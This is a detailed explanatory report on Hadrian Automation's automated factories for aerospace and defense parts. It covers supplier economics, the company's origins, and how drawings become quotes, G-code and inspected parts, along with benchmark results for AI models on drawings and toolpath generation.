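# Hadrian Automation's automated factories for aerospace and defense parts

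## Precision parts, the shops that make them, and how Hadrian began

Hadrian Automation makes precision metal parts for rockets, satellites, missiles, fighter jets and ships. It owns its factories, writes the software that runs them, and trains newcomers to work in them. Its customers are space and defense companies, which design the parts but make few themselves. Chris Power, who came to the United States from Australia, founded Hadrian in 2020 and leads it from Torrance, near Los Angeles. *LA Tech Week 2022* (Power and Hsu, 2022) traces the name to the Roman emperor, who rebuilt the infrastructure of an overextended empire.

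### How an ordinary shop makes a part

A precision component is a metal part whose dimensions must match the design very closely. Engineers call the permitted error the tolerance, and they specify it in microns (thousandths of a millimeter) for the most demanding surfaces. A human hair is roughly 70 microns thick, so a shaft with a tolerance of 10 microns is scrapped if it is off by more than a seventh of a hair's thickness.

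Aerospace companies also order these parts in small numbers. In a 2022 discussion published by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Hadrian investor, Power contrasted a car maker that needs a thousand identical widgets with a rocket company that needs five parts with very complex shapes. Somebody has to plan, program and set up each job before the machine cuts anything. That work is much the same for five pieces as for a thousand, so it adds more to the cost of each part in a small order.

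*Hadrian*, a sponsored 2022 essay in the newsletter Not Boring, whose fund holds a small stake in the company, gives a simplified account of the usual sequence. The customer sends the tolerances and a CAD (computer-aided design) model, which is a digital three-dimensional version of the part. The shop estimates material and machine time, then offers a price and a delivery date. If it wins the order, a programmer opens the model in CAM (computer-aided manufacturing) software and chooses the cutting tools and the route each should follow through the metal, called the toolpath. The software translates the toolpath into G-code, which is lines of instructions such as a position to move to and a speed to move at.

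The next step is the set-up, in which a machinist clamps a block of metal into a fixture, loads the tools, and records exactly where everything sits. This can take longer than any other step; Hadrian's machinists recalled that it used to take them an hour or more. The computer numerical control (CNC) machine then follows the G-code to cut the metal. The machinist makes one piece, adjusts if necessary, and cuts again. An inspector checks the results, often on a coordinate measuring machine (CMM), which touches or scans the part at many points to measure its dimensions. Parts that pass go to the customer, who often inspects them again. A traditional shop coordinates this work through paper and email, and much of the knowledge, such as how to clamp an awkward shape or how a given alloy behaves, exists only in the machinists' heads.

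### The shops beneath the primes

Defense contracting has layers, with prime contractors holding the contracts with the government and subcontractors supplying the primes. *The U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (Nicastro, 2024), a Congressional Research Service report, counts five primes (Lockheed Martin, RTX, Boeing, Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics), down from 51 before the mergers that the government encouraged after the Cold War. The lower layers still contain many companies. Power estimates that makers of rockets, satellites, jets and drones outsource 80% to 90% of their custom parts, mostly to small shops whose owner is also a machinist. In a 2024 interview for Breaking Defense's *How startup Hadrian plans to take over the defense manufacturing world*, he described fighter jets that depend on "one guy named Bob" ten layers down the supply chain.

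Many of the figures quoted about these shops originally came from Power, Hadrian or its investors, and they change from one version to the next. The latest versions below come from *Hadrian*, a company profile from Contrary Research by Rudansky, Harrison and Senthil (2025).

| | Power at a16z, spring 2022 | Not Boring, 2022 | Power and Hsu, October 2022 | Rudansky and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
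| Number of shops | about 3,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,000 | "thousands" |
| Yearly spending on their parts | $40–50 billion | $30–40 billion | $50 billion | over $60 billion |
| Size | 98% under $10 million revenue; usually 15 employees at most | not given | not given | 90% under 20 employees and $7 million revenue |
| Age of owner or operator | about 60 | early 60s | 62 | 63 |
| Lead time | 10–12 weeks | 6–18 weeks | not given | 8–12 weeks |
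| Late or faulty | not given | 30–40% | not given | 40% |

The late-delivery figure comes from Hadrian, according to Not Boring, and Hadrian sells a solution to late deliveries. Rudansky and colleagues give the top of the same range as a fact about the industry. Power named no survey for the ages he gave. In *Investing in Hadrian*, which explains a16z's decision to invest, Boyle (2022) put lead machinists in their mid-50s, also without a source. The "operator" aged 63 could be an owner or a machinist. For comparison, the median age of all employed Americans in 2024 was 42.2, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation and age*. Machinists are plausibly older than workers in most trades, but the exact numbers deserve little weight.

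Official statistics cover machine shops serving all industries, so they can test the other claims only roughly, but they agree with those claims on shop size. *NAICS 332710* tabulates the 1997 Economic Census, in which 84% of 23,616 shops had fewer than 20 employees. *NAICS 33271*, a page by the software vendor Mewayz, lists 17,433 shops with an average of 12 or 13 workers. Its counts are undated but look like more recent census data.

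The spending figures are harder to believe. All the shops in the Mewayz counts take in a total of $44.7 billion a year from all their customers, or about $205,000 per worker. At that rate, 3,000 shops of 15 people would take in around $9 billion. Perhaps much of the aerospace money goes to larger suppliers that are counted under other headings, such as aircraft parts. Hadrian could still win work from those suppliers, but these figures are not consistent with a $50 billion market served by tiny family shops.

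Whether the trade is shrinking depends on the data set. FRED's *Employment for Manufacturing* (2025), which carries a Bureau of Labor Statistics series, shows machine shops employing 216,000 people in 1987, 303,500 at the peak in 2014 and 267,600 in 2024, a modest decline of 12% from the peak. The census-style counts show a larger decline. Companies fell from about 23,400 in 1997 to 17,100 in the Mewayz figures, and employees from 291,000 to 218,000.

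Reported employment in the defense industry as a whole fell much more. Norquist (2023), testifying to Congress as president of the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group, said that the industry had three million workers in 1985 and 1.1 million in 2021. Power cited similar numbers to Congress in 2025. According to Nicastro's footnotes, the 1985 figure comes from an article in a Bureau of Labor Statistics journal, which puts it at 3.2 million, and the 2021 figure comes from the trade group's own report. The White House's *Strengthening the United States' Defense Industrial Base* (2026) cites Nicastro for a loss of 2.1 million jobs, which is the difference between 3.2 million and 1.1 million. The two sources may not have counted the same kinds of job. Starting in 1985 also makes the decline look larger, because that year fell in the middle of the Reagan military buildup; in 1977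 the figure was 1.9 million. Output has not fallen with employment, and production of defense and space equipment reached a record in June 2023.

Counts of companies are even less reliable. Norquist said that a net 17,045 companies had left the defense base in five years. But the trade group counted 59,678 companies in 2021, while the Department of Defense's *Industrial Capabilities Report* (2021) reported more than 100,000. The gap between the two counts is more than twice the loss Norquist described.

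There is better evidence that small suppliers are under strain. The White House chapter draws on Pentagon studies which found that lower-tier suppliers get worse payment terms and have weaker cash flow than primes, and that low-volume orders and over-customized specifications make the Pentagon an unattractive customer for small businesses. A shop in that position has little reason to buy new machines or take on apprentices. Labor is also short, though it is unclear by how much. The Pentagon's acquisition chief put open defense manufacturing jobs at more than 400,000 in written testimony to the House Armed Services Committee (2026). That is very high for an industry of 1.1 million workers and probably reflects a wider definition. Power told Breaking Defense that a prime calls him almost every day because a core supplier is going out of business. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but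 his account is consistent with the Pentagon's findings.

### From selling software to building factories

Power worked in software before manufacturing. In Australia he worked for Ento, whose product helped employers of blue-collar workers schedule shifts, and he left convinced that selling software to such businesses was the wrong way to change them.

Power estimated that Ento's clients could have become 50% to 60% more efficient, but they gained 8% to 15% because they kept their old systems and habits. He also blamed the way companies buy software. A chief financial officer signs the contract, so the vendor builds dashboards that please finance officers and change little on the floor. Ento also received little of the value it offered. It sold contracts worth $500,000 a year to companies that Power estimated could save $20 million, which left it with 2.5%. A company that owns the factory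 can hire, fire and reorganize around the software, and it can keep the savings or pass them on in lower prices.

In machining, he adds, software that turns a CAD model into G-code must account for which cutting tools the shop owns and how each machine performs, which an outside vendor seldom knows. If a shop has 40 machines, all different, the programmers must write for each one.

The argument is coherent, but its numbers come from one man's recollections of a scheduling product, not measurements from machine shops. It also leaves out the cost of buildings and machines and the risk that they stand idle, both of which a software vendor avoids.

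Power first tried to buy existing shops. In September 2018 he flew to the United States, took a room in Texas (a hotel in one account, a Dallas hostel in another) and spent weeks cold-calling hundreds of plant managers. But he testified under oath that he arrived "5 years ago", or around 2020, according to the transcript of the House Oversight Committee's *Made in the USA* (2025). The calls led him to aerospace and defense, where suppliers were small and customers were speeding up. In September 2019 he launched ADSC, a small private equity fund, to buy and modernize machine shops in that supply chain. It raised money from institutions and wealthy individuals and sent letters of intent to several shops.

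Power never completed the plan. He thought the fund would probably make money, but he came to doubt that it would fix anything. The shops he could buy were full of mismatched equipment, which makes automation hard. In Boyle's account, financial engineering does not make parts faster or cheaper, or train new machinists. Power returned the unspent capital in December 2020, and some of the fund's backers later invested in Hadrian.

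That sequence explains why sources differ slightly on when in 2020 Hadrian was founded. Rudansky and colleagues give November, Breaking Defense gives only the year, and Not Boring places the decision to build from scratch in December, when the money was returned. The first outside investment followed in March 2021.

### Plethora, the company that tried first

Two of Hadrian's earliest investors, the venture firms Founders Fund and Lux Capital, had just lost money on Plethora, a San Francisco company with a very similar idea. Plethora began work on its software in 2012 and made its first part in 2014. Customers uploaded a CAD model and immediately received a price and warnings about features that would be hard to cut. The software then generated the toolpaths and determined how to clamp the part. In June 2020 Plethora appeared to be thriving, with 88 employees, a year-old plant in Georgia,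 and growth of 4,000% between 2016 and 2019, according to Fabricating & Metalworking's *Manufacturing is the Secondary Operation for This CNC Machining Shop*. Plethora had raised $35 million, according to Not Boring, but it was failing by the time Power wound down his fund.

Plethora had already done what Power's argument recommends. It owned its factory, bought all its machines (22 mills and three lathes) from Haas, and kept them as nearly identical as it could, down to the tooling. So owning the factory and standardizing the equipment cannot be enough, and the case for Hadrian has to rest on something else.

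Investors and former employees told Not Boring that Plethora wasted years trying to automate tasks a person could do easily, accepted too many kinds of work, and arrived before customers or financiers were ready. The trade magazine's report supports the complaint about breadth, since orders ranged from ten units for a robotics company to thousands for a consumer-goods company. Plethora was hardly a defense supplier, as it was still seeking certification for its digital tools under ITAR, the US export rules for defense items and data.

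The claim that Plethora automated too much is less certain. Nick Pinkston, one of its founders, called the company a hybrid of people and computers and said, "Automation is great, but it's brittle." The software might do 99% of a job, and a person had to do the rest. Perhaps Plethora learned this too late. But the people who diagnosed its failure included investors who had since backed Hadrian, and some of Plethora's former staff had gone to work there, so they had reason to describe a mistake that Hadrian could avoid. They also did not mention the pandemic, although some of Plethora's customers cut back on new products in the spring of 2020.

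Hadrian started by making only high-precision aluminum parts, in a limited range of shapes, for space companies that cared more about speed than price. People did the work that would have taken years to automate. Aluminum is relatively easy to cut. The company estimated in 2022 that steel would be about 30% harder to automate than aluminum, and Inconel, a nickel alloy common in rocket engines, ten times harder.

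## From a customer's drawing to a price and a machine program

Before Hadrian cuts any metal, it has to interpret the customer's files, decide whether it wants the job, offer a price and a delivery date, and write a program for the machine. The company has described these steps in interviews, on its website and in job advertisements, usually in a sentence or two.

Suppose a satellite company orders five aluminum brackets. Each bracket is a plate 100 mm long, 60 mm wide and 20 mm thick, with a rectangular pocket 12 mm deep in its top face and a hole near each end for a locating pin. The holes must be between 8 and 8.015 mm across, and their centers must be 80 mm apart, give or take 0.02 mm. The numbers and choices in this invented example follow ordinary shop practice, and Hadrian's may differ.

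### Reading the drawing

A CAD model gives the bracket's exact shape, but a hole with a 15-micron tolerance looks the same in the model as one with a half-millimeter tolerance. Tolerances usually appear on a separate drawing, along with the alloy, the surface finish and notes such as "remove sharp edges". Some customers attach this information to the model. Some older military parts have no model, only a paper print.

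Hadrian's inputs are typically CAD files but can be PDFs with sketches and instructions, according to Rudansky and colleagues. In 2024 the company told Breaking Defense that one of its AI programs turns hand-drawn blueprints and CAD drawings into a "digital blueprint". On its website, Hadrian now attributes this task to Opus, the software that runs its factories, which "interprets legacy designs". None of these descriptions gives an error rate or explains how much of the result a person checks.

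For the bracket, this step should produce a structured record that other software can use, with the geometry, the alloy, the diameter and tolerance of each hole, the distance between the holes, and the notes. Attaching each note to the right feature is hard. *MillBill* (2026), a research system that writes machining programs, scores every pairing of a note with a feature based on whether the note suits that type of feature, whether the dimensions agree, and whether words such as "top" fit the location. It uses a language model to resolve ambiguous cases.

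General-purpose AI models are fairly good at reading single dimensions but much worse at understanding a whole drawing. *MechVQA* (Kou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents 20,778 questions, produced largely with the help of AI models, about 3,281 mechanical drawings from textbooks, handbooks and design websites. Among general-purpose models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest on the questions about dimensions and annotations, at 87.7%.

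*LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 newer models on complete, dense sheets, with questions that often required combining information from several views. An answer counted only if all its essential content was right. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got 58.8% of the mechanical questions right. In a sample of errors from all the drawings, which included architectural and transportation plans, the largest group, 47%, came from failing to work out how parts of the drawing relate to each other. Only 12% came from misreading a local detail, such as a number or symbol.

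Neither test included GPT-6 Astra or later models, so the best current scores are probably higher. Software around the model also affects accuracy. Li and colleagues raised the average accuracy of four models from 36% to 49% by supplying four overlapping close-ups along with the full sheet. Hadrian may well have built something similar for its own drawings. Even at 90% accuracy, though, a shop would want a person to check the result, because acting on a wrong reading produces scrap.

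### Whether to make the part, and at what price

Hadrian next reviews the part for manufacturability, often called design for manufacturing (DFM). Rudansky and colleagues describe a software module for assessing whether Hadrian can and should make the part, and how much it will cost. In February 2024, four manufacturing engineers were using it to review drawings and CAD files. The software then proposed a price, a lead time and whether to accept the order.

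One job of Copilot, Hadrian's in-house CAD and CAM software, is to automate this review. Copilot also automates the programming of cutting machines and the coordinate measuring machines that inspect parts, according to *Backend Software Engineer (CMM Team)*, a Hadrian job advertisement. Engineers are still involved. *Lead Manufacturing Engineer, CNC*, an advertisement for a job on the team that plans whole factories for customers, asks for someone who can review drawings for manufacturability "rapidly".

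A shop deciding whether it can make the bracket would look first at the pocket. A spinning cutter cannot leave a square inside corner, because the corner's radius can't be smaller than the cutter's. Any cutter up to 10 mm wide can make corners with a 5 mm radius, but a 0.5 mm radius requires a cutter only 1 mm wide to reach 12 mm down, where it will bend or snap easily. A drill can easily make the holes, which are only two and a half times as deep as they are wide, but it will not reliably hold a 15-micron tolerance on its own.

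Hadrian has limited freedom to fix an awkward design. Power told Contrary Research that customer requirements largely determine how the company makes a part, and that Hadrian cannot tell customers they are doing something slightly wrong. An engineer could presumably ask the satellite company for rounder corners, but could not add them without asking.

Hadrian has not explained how it decides whether a part is worth making. A shop would normally consider how well the job suits its machines and standard tools, whether it has capacity, and whether more orders are likely to follow. An order for five brackets from a startup that may change the design next month would be unattractive because repeat orders would be unlikely. Rudansky and colleagues report that Hadrian has found fast-changing startups harder to serve. In August 2024 it bought Datum Source, which matches customers with outside shops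 that make small batches, so Hadrian now has somewhere to send such work.

The price per part depends heavily on the size of the order. Suppose programming and set-up take five hours at $120 an hour. That adds $120 to the cost of each of the five brackets, but only 60 cents each on an order of a thousand. A cutter could clear the pocket in about a minute, so an error in estimating the programming time would change the quote for five far more than an error in estimating the cutting time.

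Programming also limits the delivery dates a shop can offer. *Can AI help America make stuff again?* (Kahn, 2025) describes MSP Manufacturing, an aviation supplier in Indiana that would not quote for orders due in less than three weeks. It began to accept them, at premium prices, after it bought programming software from the London company CloudNC.

### Writing the machine program

Once Hadrian accepts a job, a programmer or CAM software decides how to cut the part. For the bracket, the first decision is how to hold it. The shop could start with a 110 × 70 × 30 mm block and grip the lowest few millimeters in a vise while the machine cuts the top, the sides, the pocket and both holes. An operator would then turn the block over, and the machine would remove the leftover metal that the vise had gripped. Both holes belong in the same set-up, because clamping the block again after cutting the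 first hole could shift it by more than the 0.02 mm allowed on their spacing.

The next step is to choose the tools. An 8 mm cutter suits the pocket better than a 10 mm one because it can sweep around the corners instead of stopping in them. For each hole, a 7.8 mm drill removes most of the metal, and a reamer, a tool that shaves a hole to an accurate diameter, takes it to size. *MillBill* also reams or bores any hole too precise for a drill. A sensible order is to flatten the top face, rough out the pocket, finish the pocket, and then drill and ream the holes. Roughing comes early because heavy cuts push and heat the metal, which could spoil finished surfaces.

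The material and the tool determine the speeds. In aluminum, a cutting edge might travel at 250 meters a minute. The edge of an 8 mm cutter travels about 25 mm in one revolution (π × 8), so the spindle should turn about 10,000 times a minute. If the cutter has three teeth and advances 0.05 mm per tooth, it can move 3 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 1,500 mm a minute.

The slightly simplified G-code below drills the first hole. X and Y are distances in millimeters from a corner of the bracket, and Z is the height above its top face.

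| G-code | Plain translation |
|---|---|
| `T3 M6` | Load tool 3, the 7.8 mm drill |
| `S5000 M3` | Spin it clockwise at 5,000 revolutions a minute |
| `G54 G0 X10 Y30` | Using the corner position recorded at set-up, move quickly to a point above the first hole |
| `G43 H3 Z5` | Move down to 5 mm above the metal, allowing for the recorded length of tool 3 |
| `G1 Z-23 F750` | Drill to a depth of 23 mm, advancing 750 mm a minute |
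| `G0 Z5` | Pull out quickly |

The drill has a cone-shaped tip, so it goes 3 mm deeper than the thickness of the finished bracket. The extra depth does no harm, since the machine later cuts away the metal below.

How much of this Hadrian has automated is less clear than some accounts suggest. Rudansky and colleagues write that Hadrian's CAM software creates the G-code and that programming takes a couple of hours. Defense Tech Signals' *Signal Brief*, a 2026 newsletter profile, goes further, saying that Opus converts CAD designs into toolpaths "without manual programming".

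Hadrian's hiring does not fit that description. Its job posting *CAM Programmer*, which appeared after the company announced its Arizona factory in July 2025, offers $100,000 to $180,000 a year to people who will write programs for complex, close-tolerance parts. They design the fixtures in NX, a Siemens design package, and work in hyperMILL, a commercial CAM package, using Copilot every day. They also write set-up instructions for colleagues with little experience.

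The newsletter is more recent than that advertisement, and Hadrian may have automated more since. But Hadrian's *Computational Geometry Software Engineer* listing, on a job board in 2026, still describes connecting Copilot to NX and hyperMILL. Most likely, Copilot generates much of the program and an experienced programmer completes and checks it.

### Why programming is hard to automate

Each choice affects the others. A narrower cutter reaches tighter corners but bends more, so it needs lighter cuts and more time. Clamping the block differently changes which faces the tools can reach, and therefore the order of the cuts. Theo Saville, who runs CloudNC, told Kahn that working out how to make a part involves "like 30 subproblems", including vibration, heat, the build-up of metal chips, and the machine's power. He and his co-founder spent eight years on software that could handle them. It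 combines small AI models, each trained on one subproblem, with more conventional programs.

The results at MSP are encouraging but well short of full automation. The software programmed one part in seven minutes, and a programmer then spent 15 minutes refining the program. The whole job used to take 90 minutes. MSP lets operators use the software only after they have shown they can produce a part without it.

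Every cut also changes the metal that the next tool meets. In *CNCGEN*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to choose operations and generate toolpaths, using most of a set of about 50,000 computer-generated examples. They scored the simulated results from 0 to 1 by how closely the metal removed matched the metal that should have been removed. The full model scored 0.90. A version that planned its toolpaths without tracking the remaining metal scored 0.31, even though it chose the right sequence of operations almost exactly as often, so a correct sequence is poor evidence of a correct program.

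The most recent test is *MillBill*, from November 2026. It tested several systems on 100 parts from GrabCAD, a public library of CAD models. Each system was given the part, the starting block, the material, a list of available tools and the machine's limits. Some systems were general-purpose AI models that wrote their own code for the toolpaths. In MillBill's own system, a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, adjusts a standard plan, and conventional geometry software calculates the toolpaths, simulates the cutting and reports errors. *MillBill* simulated every program and measured how much of the part's surface came within 0.1 mm of the design.

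| System | Surface within 0.1 mm of the design |
|---|---|
| Uncut block | 10.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, writing its own code | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, writing its own code | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing its own code | 94.3% |
| MillBill without a language model | 97.0% |
| MillBill with Qwen3.8-27B | 97.4% |

On its own, Qwen left the average part worse than an untouched block. MillBill, which includes Qwen, was the best system, but nearly all of its score came from the geometry software, and Qwen added only 0.4 percentage points. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-6 Astra, which had a budget of $2 per part and no feedback from the simulator, while MillBill could try up to three times. MillBill scored 95.6% with a single try. When the developers tightened the limit to 0.05 mm, GPT-6 Astra was slightly ahead.

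These scores are averages over surface area. Each of the bracket's holes makes up about 2% of that area, so a program could get one completely wrong, ruin the bracket, and still score more than 97%. Even the stricter limit of 0.05 mm is much looser than the holes require. The simulation also does not check threads or model clamps, vibration, tool wear or tool bending, which together make up much of the difficulty of close-tolerance work.

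### Power's argument about tools, machines and data

Power objects to outside software because the vendor seldom knows a shop's tools and machines and will "never have enough data or context about what's going on in the physical world". His objection applies most directly to this step.

The six lines of G-code above show what he means. They work only if position 3 holds a 7.8 mm drill and the machine has the drill's correct length on record. In another shop, position 3 might hold a different tool, and the same program could wreck the part. A slower spindle would need different feeds. G-code also has many dialects, and *GLLM*, a system described in *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (2026), has to look up reference material to handle them. *Few-Shot VLM-Based G-Code and HMI Verification in CNC Machining* (2025) treats knowledge of the machine and process conditions as a requirement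 for writing G-code.

But a shop can give a vendor a list of its tools and the limits of its machines, and *MillBill* takes both as inputs. CloudNC has sold its software to hundreds of customers, mostly small and medium-sized American machine shops. Its investors include Lockheed Martin, the kind of company Hadrian hopes to supply. So Power is wrong if he means that outside software cannot write useful programs.

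He is more convincing about knowledge that nobody has written down, such as how a given machine vibrates or how far a long cutter bends in a deep pocket. CloudNC seems to agree, since it runs a 15-person factory in Essex, partly to collect data. It has also yet to show that selling the software is a good business. In 2024 it had sales of about $3 million and lost about $22 million.

According to TBPN Digest's *Hadrian CEO Chris Power on autonomous factories, the US manufacturing deficit* (2025), a written summary of an interview, Power also said that off-the-shelf AI models and CAM tools do not work for Hadrian. He said this is partly because ITAR export rules cover so much of American precision manufacturing that almost no training data is public. Hadrian's own models work, he said, because the company produces a labeled manufacturing dataset in real time inside its factory, which he said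 no other company does.

ITAR is probably not the main reason for the shortage of public machining data, though it is reasonable to think it keeps many defense drawings and programs out of public datasets. Saville described the same shortage without mentioning export controls. Shops keep their programs to themselves, neither the machine makers nor the software companies have them, and almost nobody records the approaches that failed. Machinists also never wrote down much of what they knew. CloudNC, too, captures data while making parts for paying customers, so Hadrian is unlikely to be the only company doing something similar. It is unclear what Power meant about off-the-shelf CAM tools, but his programmers use one, hyperMILL.

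The claim that specialized data helps has better support. Kou and colleagues trained a small open model on their drawings and questions, which raised its score from 60% to 85%. GLM-4.6V, the best general-purpose model overall, scored 79%. Some of the gain may come from learning the style of the questions, since the test questions came from the same collection. Zhou and colleagues' model did worse on real jobs than on artificial ones. On 800 records from real machining, which 50 specialists had helped to select, its score fell from 0.90 to 0.81, and the share of unwanted metal left behind rose from 4% to 18%.

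A company with thousands of real jobs on file could plausibly close such a gap. Zhou and colleagues' records suggest that a useful label might include the part, the starting block, each operation and its toolpath, and the metal left after every step. Hadrian could add the finished part's measured dimensions and note which programs a machinist had to correct, but whether it does so is unknown. Power did not give the dataset's size in the summary, or any test results for the models trained on it.

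### Where the chain breaks

Many failures start with the drawing. Suppose the satellite company forgets to put a tolerance on the 80 mm distance between the bracket's holes. By convention, the shop applies a default from the title block, the box in the corner of the sheet that also lists the part number and material. If the default is 0.1 mm, Hadrian could make a bracket that passes inspection but does not fit the satellite. A drawing can also contradict the CAD model, often because an engineer updated one and forgot the other. Software may be able to detect the conflict, but only the customer can say which version is right, and waiting for an answer uses up some of the time that automation saved.

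AI models do not yet detect such problems reliably. Kou and colleagues had experts alter some drawings by deleting necessary dimensions, adding redundant ones or inserting wrong sizes. Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 78% of the questions about these anomalies correctly, and the specially trained model 87%. The drawings came from public sources that follow standard conventions. The researchers left out old blueprints and the drafting habits of individual companies, but Hadrian has to deal with both when a prime asks it to take over a part from a supplier that is closing. *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), which presents a system for searching 770,000 engineering documents, warns that badly degraded sheets and unusual title blocks can make the system's results less accurate.

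Unusual materials cause trouble later, when the shop plans the cutting. If the bracket were Inconel instead of aluminum, with the same shape and tolerances, a typical cutting speed would fall from 250 meters a minute to about 30, and the spindle speed from 10,000 revolutions a minute to about 1,200. The tools would wear much faster, and the programmer would have to reconsider the depth of each cut and perhaps the clamping. Published data gives only a starting point for these choices. *MillBill* uses representative cutting data rather than figures for particular manufacturers' tools, and its developers tested only materials already in its database. Programmers learn the rest by experience, which Hadrian still looks for. Its advertisement for CAM programmers lists work with steels, titanium and Inconel among the things that would set an applicant apart.

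## Cutting and inspecting parts with few people present

Once the bracket has a program, Hadrian wants people to prepare the metal and tools during the day and machines to cut the part and do much of the measuring, including overnight. Hadrian's job advertisements describe a good deal of manual work, although Power told Rudansky and colleagues that the only manual job is to "put the block of metal on and press go".

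### The machining cell

Hadrian buys its cutting machines, and Rudansky and colleagues name the German maker Hermle as a supplier. In 2025 Power said he could not source machines in the United States and bought them from Germany, South Korea and Japan, according to TBPN Digest. Robot arms move metal around the factory and hold it during some cuts. Chris Baker, the vice president of operations, described a storage area that some employees call "the big parking lot". It holds blocks waiting for a machine and parts finished at night, when nobody is there to unload them.

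Hermle's RS 1 robot cell is an example of how machines can cut parts with few people present, though Hadrian's system may differ. A person clamps blocks to pallets, which are metal plates that fit the machine in a known position. The robot stores the pallets in a rack, loads them one at a time, and changes its own grippers. The person can prepare the next pallet while the machine cuts, so set-up no longer stops production. Hadrian's machinists told Not Boring in 2022 that they could have a pallet ready within 20 minutes, partly because a colleague had assembled the tools the night before.

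Power said that everyone leaves by 5:30 p.m. and the machines then run by themselves. Hadrian's *Factory Technician*, an October 2025 job advertisement, gives a 7:30 a.m. start for the "1st shift" in Torrance, so an unattended night would last up to 14 hours. (The name "1st shift" leaves open that other people may now work later.) If a bracket takes 10 minutes to cut, one machine could make 84 in that time, but the satellite company's order of five would take only 50 minutes. To fill the night, the rack must hold blocks for many different jobs, and the machine must already contain the tools for all of them.

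Other companies also cut difficult aerospace parts unattended. In a shop tour by Modern Machine Shop, a manager at a company with about 520 employees described cutting Inconel around the clock with the lights out on a five-pallet system. The fixture travels with the part from one operation to the next, so nobody has to reclamp it. Hadrian would differ by doing this with a constantly changing mix of parts and a newly trained workforce.

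### Why identical machines help

Shops full of mismatched machines, which Power complains about, need more programming. Suppose a factory has 50 jobs and 40 machines of ten types. If any job might go to any machine, programmers could need 500 versions of their programs, compared with 50 if all the machines were the same type. With identical machines, the scheduler can also send a job to any free machine, and a fix that works on one will probably work on the rest. Standard fixtures help too, because a robot needs only one way to grip pallets if they all have the same base.

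Machines of the same model differ by several microns, and each one changes as it warms up and wears. Software can treat them as interchangeable only if someone measures those differences and corrects for them. An earlier, undated version of Hadrian's *CNC Controls Engineer* job ad listed automating that calibration as one of the engineer's tasks.

Hadrian's machines have also become more varied. *CNC Controls Engineer* (2026), posted in July, called for someone to develop a "universal controller interface" for "diverse machining platforms". It listed experience with Fanuc, Siemens or Heidenhain controllers; the earlier version didn't include Siemens. *CNC Machining Engineering Specialist* (2026) called for knowledge of gantry mills about eight meters long, large lathes, and machines that erode metal with electric sparks. Hadrian probably needs some of this equipment for ship parts, which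 can be far bigger than satellite brackets. A common interface could hide the differences in commands, but an eight-meter machine will still bend and expand differently from a small one.

### What people do before the cut

New technicians at Hadrian usually start in a department that handles the work before and after machining. They receive raw metal and cut it to size on an automated bandsaw. They also assemble cutting tools in their holders in the tool crib and measure them on a pre-setter, a device that records each tool's dimensions before it goes into a machine. One of Hadrian's expert machinists spent three months with its software engineers making the pre-setter easy enough for a beginner to use, according to Not Boring.

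People also decide how to hold each part. Not Boring reported in 2022 that a couple of PhDs might need five years to write software that makes this decision, which a trained person finds relatively easy. AI has improved a lot since then, but Hadrian's job ads for both CAM and CMM programmers still include designing fixtures. Power generally prefers to automate about 80% of the work and simplify the rest, because automating everything "would take a decade".

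### Measuring and correcting during the cut

In an ordinary shop, a machinist watches and listens to the cut, checks the tools for wear, and adjusts the machine. An unattended machine needs sensors and rules to do the same.

The machine first locates the block by picking up a touch probe in place of a cutting tool and touching the block's sides and top. It calculates the block's position from those contacts and sets the origin from which the program measures every move. If the block sits 0.2 mm left of its programmed position, the machine shifts all its movements 0.2 mm left.

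Next, it checks the tools. Power says that each part Hadrian makes needs 40 to 200 different cutting tools. In his example, a skilled machinist might judge that a tool that lasts 1,000 minutes has become 5 microns shorter and enter the change by hand. Hadrian instead scans each tool to make a digital model of its shape, then measures the tool with a laser inside the machine at every tool change.

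A 5-micron error can be harmless or ruin a part, depending on the feature. Suppose the cutter that makes the bracket's pocket is 5 microns shorter than its recorded length. The machine uses that length to calculate how far to lower the spindle, so the tip stops 5 microns too high and the pocket is 11.995 mm deep instead of 12 mm. If the tolerance on the depth is 0.1 mm, the error is too small to matter.

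Now suppose the shop finishes the holes with a 6 mm milling cutter that moves in a circle, instead of the reamer described earlier. The holes must be between 8.000 and 8.015 mm across, so the programmer aims for the middle, 8.0075 mm. The machine moves the cutter's center around a circle whose radius is the hole's radius minus the cutter's:

4.00375 − 3.000 = 1.00375 mm

If wear has reduced the cutter's radius by 5 microns, to 2.995 mm, the hole will have this diameter:

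2 × (1.00375 + 2.995) = 7.9975 mm

The hole is now 2.5 microns too small, and the bracket fails. The 5-micron error has doubled because it affects both sides of the hole. If the laser detects the wear, the machine can change the recorded radius to 2.995 mm, and the next hole will come out at 8.0075 mm. A reamer can't be corrected this way because its own diameter sets the size of the hole, so a technician has to replace it once it wears too far.

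Little of the wear is likely to happen during this order. If the cutter loses 5 microns evenly over 1,000 minutes and spends two minutes on each bracket, it loses 0.05 microns over all five. The danger is wear from earlier jobs. The tool may have already spent 900 minutes on other customers' parts, so its record has to follow it from job to job and machine to machine. At two dimensions per tool, a part that needs 200 tools depends on 400 numbers, which is why Power calls this "really hard data to manage".

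Measuring at ten seconds a tool would also add about seven minutes to each part for 40 tools, and 33 minutes for 200. A shop can reduce the time per part by clamping several parts together and using each tool on all of them before changing it. In the earlier advertisement for a controls engineer, Hadrian wanted a flexible way to program several parts at once.

The laser can also detect a broken tool, since a drill that is suddenly several millimeters short is easy to recognize. The machine can then stop, or set the damaged part aside and continue with a spare drill. If a drill snaps in the first hole and the break goes undetected, the reamer will hit the broken piece, and the machine may go on to damage every block in the rack. The machine must also check before the night begins that each tool has enough life left. A cutter that lasts 1,000 minutes in aluminum could work through a 14-hour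 night, but tools for Inconel may last only tens of minutes, so the machine would need many spares.

Measuring the tools does not catch every error, because heat can misplace a hole even if the tool is perfect. Aluminum expands by about 23 millionths of its length for each degree Celsius. If cutting leaves the bracket 10 °C warmer than the standard measuring temperature of 20 °C, holes drilled exactly 80 mm apart will be 18 microns too close together once it cools, which is nearly the full 20-micron tolerance. Vibration can also leave ripples on a surface, and loose chips can lodge under a part and tilt it.

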